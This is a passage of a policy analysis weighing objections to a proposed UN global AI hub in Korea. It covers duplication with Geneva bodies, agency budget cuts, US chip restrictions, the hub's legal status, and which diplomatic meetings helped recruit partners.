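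The Fund's first projects came two years after it opened, which is also a warning for the hub. The Fund needed staff in place before its board could judge proposals, and donors had to pledge money. The hub could start smaller, with a single tool and borrowed engineers. But even if Korea holds an opening ceremony in 2027, the man in Nepal could wait until 2029 or later for his program.

### The case against a hub in Korea

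The most common objection to the hub is that AI for Good in Geneva and the General Assembly's AI bodies already do this work. Breeze in Busan argues that the core of this system is settled, but that nobody has decided where the UN should train officials, run demonstrations or develop tools that several agencies need. Korea could host some of that work without replacing anything in Geneva.

This answer suits the third role well but the first poorly. The ITU has written technical standards since the telegraph era, and a Korean guideline would compete with ITU and UNESCO standards for the attention of the same overworked officials. Testing programs against existing standards would avoid that competition.

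UN budget cuts are a harder problem. UNHCR lost nearly 5,000 staff in 2025, more than a quarter of its workforce, and the WHO's member states set its budget for 2026 and 2027 about a fifth below the original proposal. If each of the nine UN bodies sent three people to Korea, the postings alone would cost more than $5 million a year. UNHCR has just closed field offices and would find it hard to explain such postings to its remaining staff.

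Supporters can reply that sharing tools saves money, since nine agencies would not each have to buy a translation system. UN bodies were also moving posts out of New York and Geneva to save on rent and salaries, but mostly to cheaper cities such as Nairobi, which is also much closer to the people they serve. Korea will probably have to pay for the staff itself, at least at first. The agencies would then have less reason to refuse, but the hub would depend more on continued support from the National Assembly.

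Korea's alliance with the United States worries people who want a platform that every country can trust. Breeze in Busan argues that Korea does not have to be neutral if it can keep the hub from becoming a tool of one power.

If a health ministry asked the hub to compare an American model with a Chinese one that it could download free, and the Chinese model did better, the hub would have to publish that result even if Washington objected. Computing power could be a bigger problem, because American rules restrict where Nvidia's best chips can go, and members of Congress have tried to extend the restrictions to remote use. If the hub relied on those chips, the United States might in effect decide which countries' researchers could use them. Korea can reduce this risk by agreeing on access rules with its UN partners before the first dispute and by using more than one supplier.

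The unclear legal status is the most serious of these objections because it affects almost everything else. The government wants something other than a single international organisation, and Incheon describes a campus where staff of international organisations live and work alongside Korean partners. A campus is a place, so it cannot sign a contract or be held responsible for a mistake. If the program misreads the Nepali worker's contract, he would need to know whether to complain to the ILO, the IOM, the Korean ministry or the company that wrote the software. He might also be unable to sue, because UN bodies are generally immune from lawsuits.

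Germany offers a practical model. In 1995 it signed an agreement with the UN covering the headquarters of the UN Volunteers programme in Bonn, and it later applied the terms to other UN bodies that moved there. They now share a campus but remain separate institutions. Korea could likewise sign with one willing agency and let the rest join on similar terms. That would settle the status of the offices and their staff, but the partners would still need a separate contract for each shared tool, naming the body that owns it, handles complaints and can withdraw it.

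Some Korean critics worry that the hub will do too little for Korea. Kim Dong-hwan, head of the Korean AI company 42Maru, warned in 전자신문's *[AI와 디지털전환] 유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026) that a hub cut off from domestic industry could end up as a diplomatic symbol. He wanted Korean companies to have formal routes into the hub's projects and international public procurement. He also argued that people would judge the hub more by the social problems it solved than by how advanced its models were.

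Kim Dong-hwan has an obvious interest in the first point, but Korean taxpayers will also ask what they are getting. Even if no work were reserved for them, Korean companies could bid for contracts on the same terms as everyone else and would have the advantage of being nearby.

### Did the New York meetings make a difference?

In March, Kim met the heads of five of the hub's nine UN partners: UNICEF and UNDP in New York, and the ILO, IOM and WHO in Geneva. The ITU and the WFP signed the same letter, and UNEP and UNHCR joined later, all without a reported meeting with him on the trip. Agencies evidently didn't need to meet the prime minister to join, so ordinary contacts between officials probably did the most to recruit them.

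UNICEF is the most likely exception, because it did not sign until Russell's visit to Seoul or later. The New York meeting may have kept a hesitant UNICEF in the talks.

The meeting with Guterres has had the least visible effect on the project. The Secretariat was not among the partners in March, May or October. Its absence matters because it supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, the UN's own AI bodies that critics expect the hub to duplicate. An agreement on who does what would best answer those critics. Korea will have to seek it from the next Secretary-General, who takes office in January, just as Incheon expects to submit its proposal.
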